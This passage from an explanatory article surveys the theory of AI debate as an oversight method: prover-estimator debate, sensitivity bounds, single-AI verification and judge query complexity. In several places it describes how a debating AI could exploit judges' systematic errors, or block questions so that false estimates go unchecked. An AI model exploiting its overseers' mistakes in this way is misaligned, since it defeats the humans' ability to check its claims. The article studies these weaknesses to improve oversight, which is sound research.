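The proof also has practical limits. It allows Bob to use computing power that grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten. To show that a good enough Bob exists, the proof uses a procedure that nobody could run because it needs the correct answers, so training would have to find him another way. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in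 July 2026.

Prover-estimator debate doesn't protect judges from their own systematic errors. Suppose the final question is whether the "(4.2)" is a profit, and people reliably but wrongly say yes. An honest Bob puts the chance that it's a profit at 5%. Alice says his estimate is too low, the person agrees with her, and she gains 0.95. If Bob had predicted the person's mistake and said 95%, he would have lost only 0.05. Training therefore rewards Bob for predicting what people will say, even when they are wrong.

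AISI's research agenda includes the question of whether the estimator could be allowed to block questions that exploit human bias. The July 2026 version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues still lists systematic human error as future work. One obstacle is that the debate relies on the person's answer at the end to catch a dishonest Bob. If Bob could block that question, he could give a false estimate that no one could check. A small budget for blocking questions limits this, but the more easily the argument breaks, the smaller the budget has to be.

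### How much blocking an argument can survive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) helps to show how small the budget would have to be. It offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues with that part.

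Suppose Alice needs a majority of the published papers to support her claim, and she falsely says that two-thirds do. If there is no majority, she must have wrongly cited at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one by picking at random from those she cited. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single wrongly cited paper may be enough to overturn the result, and his chance could be only one in 50. The protocol lets Bob object to an argument that depends on such a narrow margin.

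The sensitivity, which is the same quantity as ρ in prover-estimator debate, is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If each of d rounds has a sensitivity of at most ρ, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For a sensitivity of 4 and five rounds, this lower bound is one in 1,024, so about 3,070 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of catching the claim. If every claim has 99 parts, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion questions.

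Bob doesn't have to know which part is false, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions can do substantially better. But in their model the human answers define what is true, so if people misread the brackets, the "honest" strategy is to misread them too.

One of their lemmas implies that Irving's rule can let an unlimited Bob defeat a true argument even when people answered every question correctly. Suppose every step in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the small questions at the end are different. However we weight those questions, changing the answers to some set of them with at most 1/ρ^d of the total weight will overturn the conclusion. If 1/ρ^d is no larger than ε, Bob can therefore always defeat the argument.

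| Rounds of splitting | Weight that is enough to overturn the claim (sensitivity 4) | Can Bob always win when ε is 1%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | No |
| 2 | 6.25% | No |
| 3 | 1.6% | No |
| 4 | 0.4% | Yes |

Unanimous majorities of 25 are less sensitive, but even they fail after eight rounds. This is a serious limitation because debate saves the most human effort on claims that need many rounds. Concentrating μ on the questions in a single argument doesn't help, since the lemma holds for any weighting. Developers would need either much more reliable judges (a much smaller ε) or arguments with enough overlapping support to keep the sensitivity close to 1 at each step.

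### Other recent theory

Chen and colleagues drop the second debater. A single AI must prove the result it reports for a computation that uses human answers, and a checker asks people about a few of those answers. The protocol assumes that the result would stay the same if up to a certain share of the human answers changed. Suppose the computation uses 10,000 human answers and gives the same result even if 100 are wrong. The AI would have to misreport more than 100 answers to fake a different result. Each random check would then have more than a 1% chance of finding a misreported answer, and about 300 checks would find at least one 95% of the time. The full protocol is more complicated because some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

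This ε is a share of the questions in the computation, whereas Irving's is a share of μ. The two assumptions are similar in that both require a conclusion that survives a few human mistakes. The single-AI version is better protected against systematic error in one way, because the computation is fixed at the start and the AI can't steer it towards questions that people get wrong. But somebody has to specify the computation, and people may still be wrong about far more than 1% of its questions if the questions share a subject that confuses them.

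Other work has reduced how much a judge must check. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. For a computation with s steps, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step, and the other, Bob, points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads only 23 bits. The researchers prove that for essentially every problem that debate can solve efficiently, a number of bits proportional to log n is enough, where n is the length of the input.

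That makes oversight less work, but the definition assumes that the judge reads every bit correctly. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of misreading each of the 23 bits, about 21% of debates would contain at least one misreading. Repeating the debate could correct those random errors, but it couldn't correct errors on a kind of step that the judge always misreads.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* allows for judges who carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on limits, for each round, on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in performing it. Users of the method have to supply both limits. As with μ, an average from ordinary questions is not enough if the AI can choose questions on which people perform much worse.

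### No tests with people so far

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing Irving's rule with human judges. AISI says in its research agenda that prover-estimator debate hasn't been tested empirically either, and asks researchers to try it with human participants. It also calls for experiments on whether small changes in people's answers lead to very different results, which would show how stable real arguments are.

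People can't fully play the debaters in a test of the version with Cliff, because nobody can save a person's state of mind and restore it after each question. AI models can now play those parts, with people as the judges. Researchers could start with questions that most people are known to get wrong and mix in easier ones to control how much of μ the errors make up. They could then vary Bob's budget and count how many false claims he stops and how many true ones he defeats. Testing budgets below the judges' real error rate would be especially useful, since developers are most likely to err by setting the budget too low.
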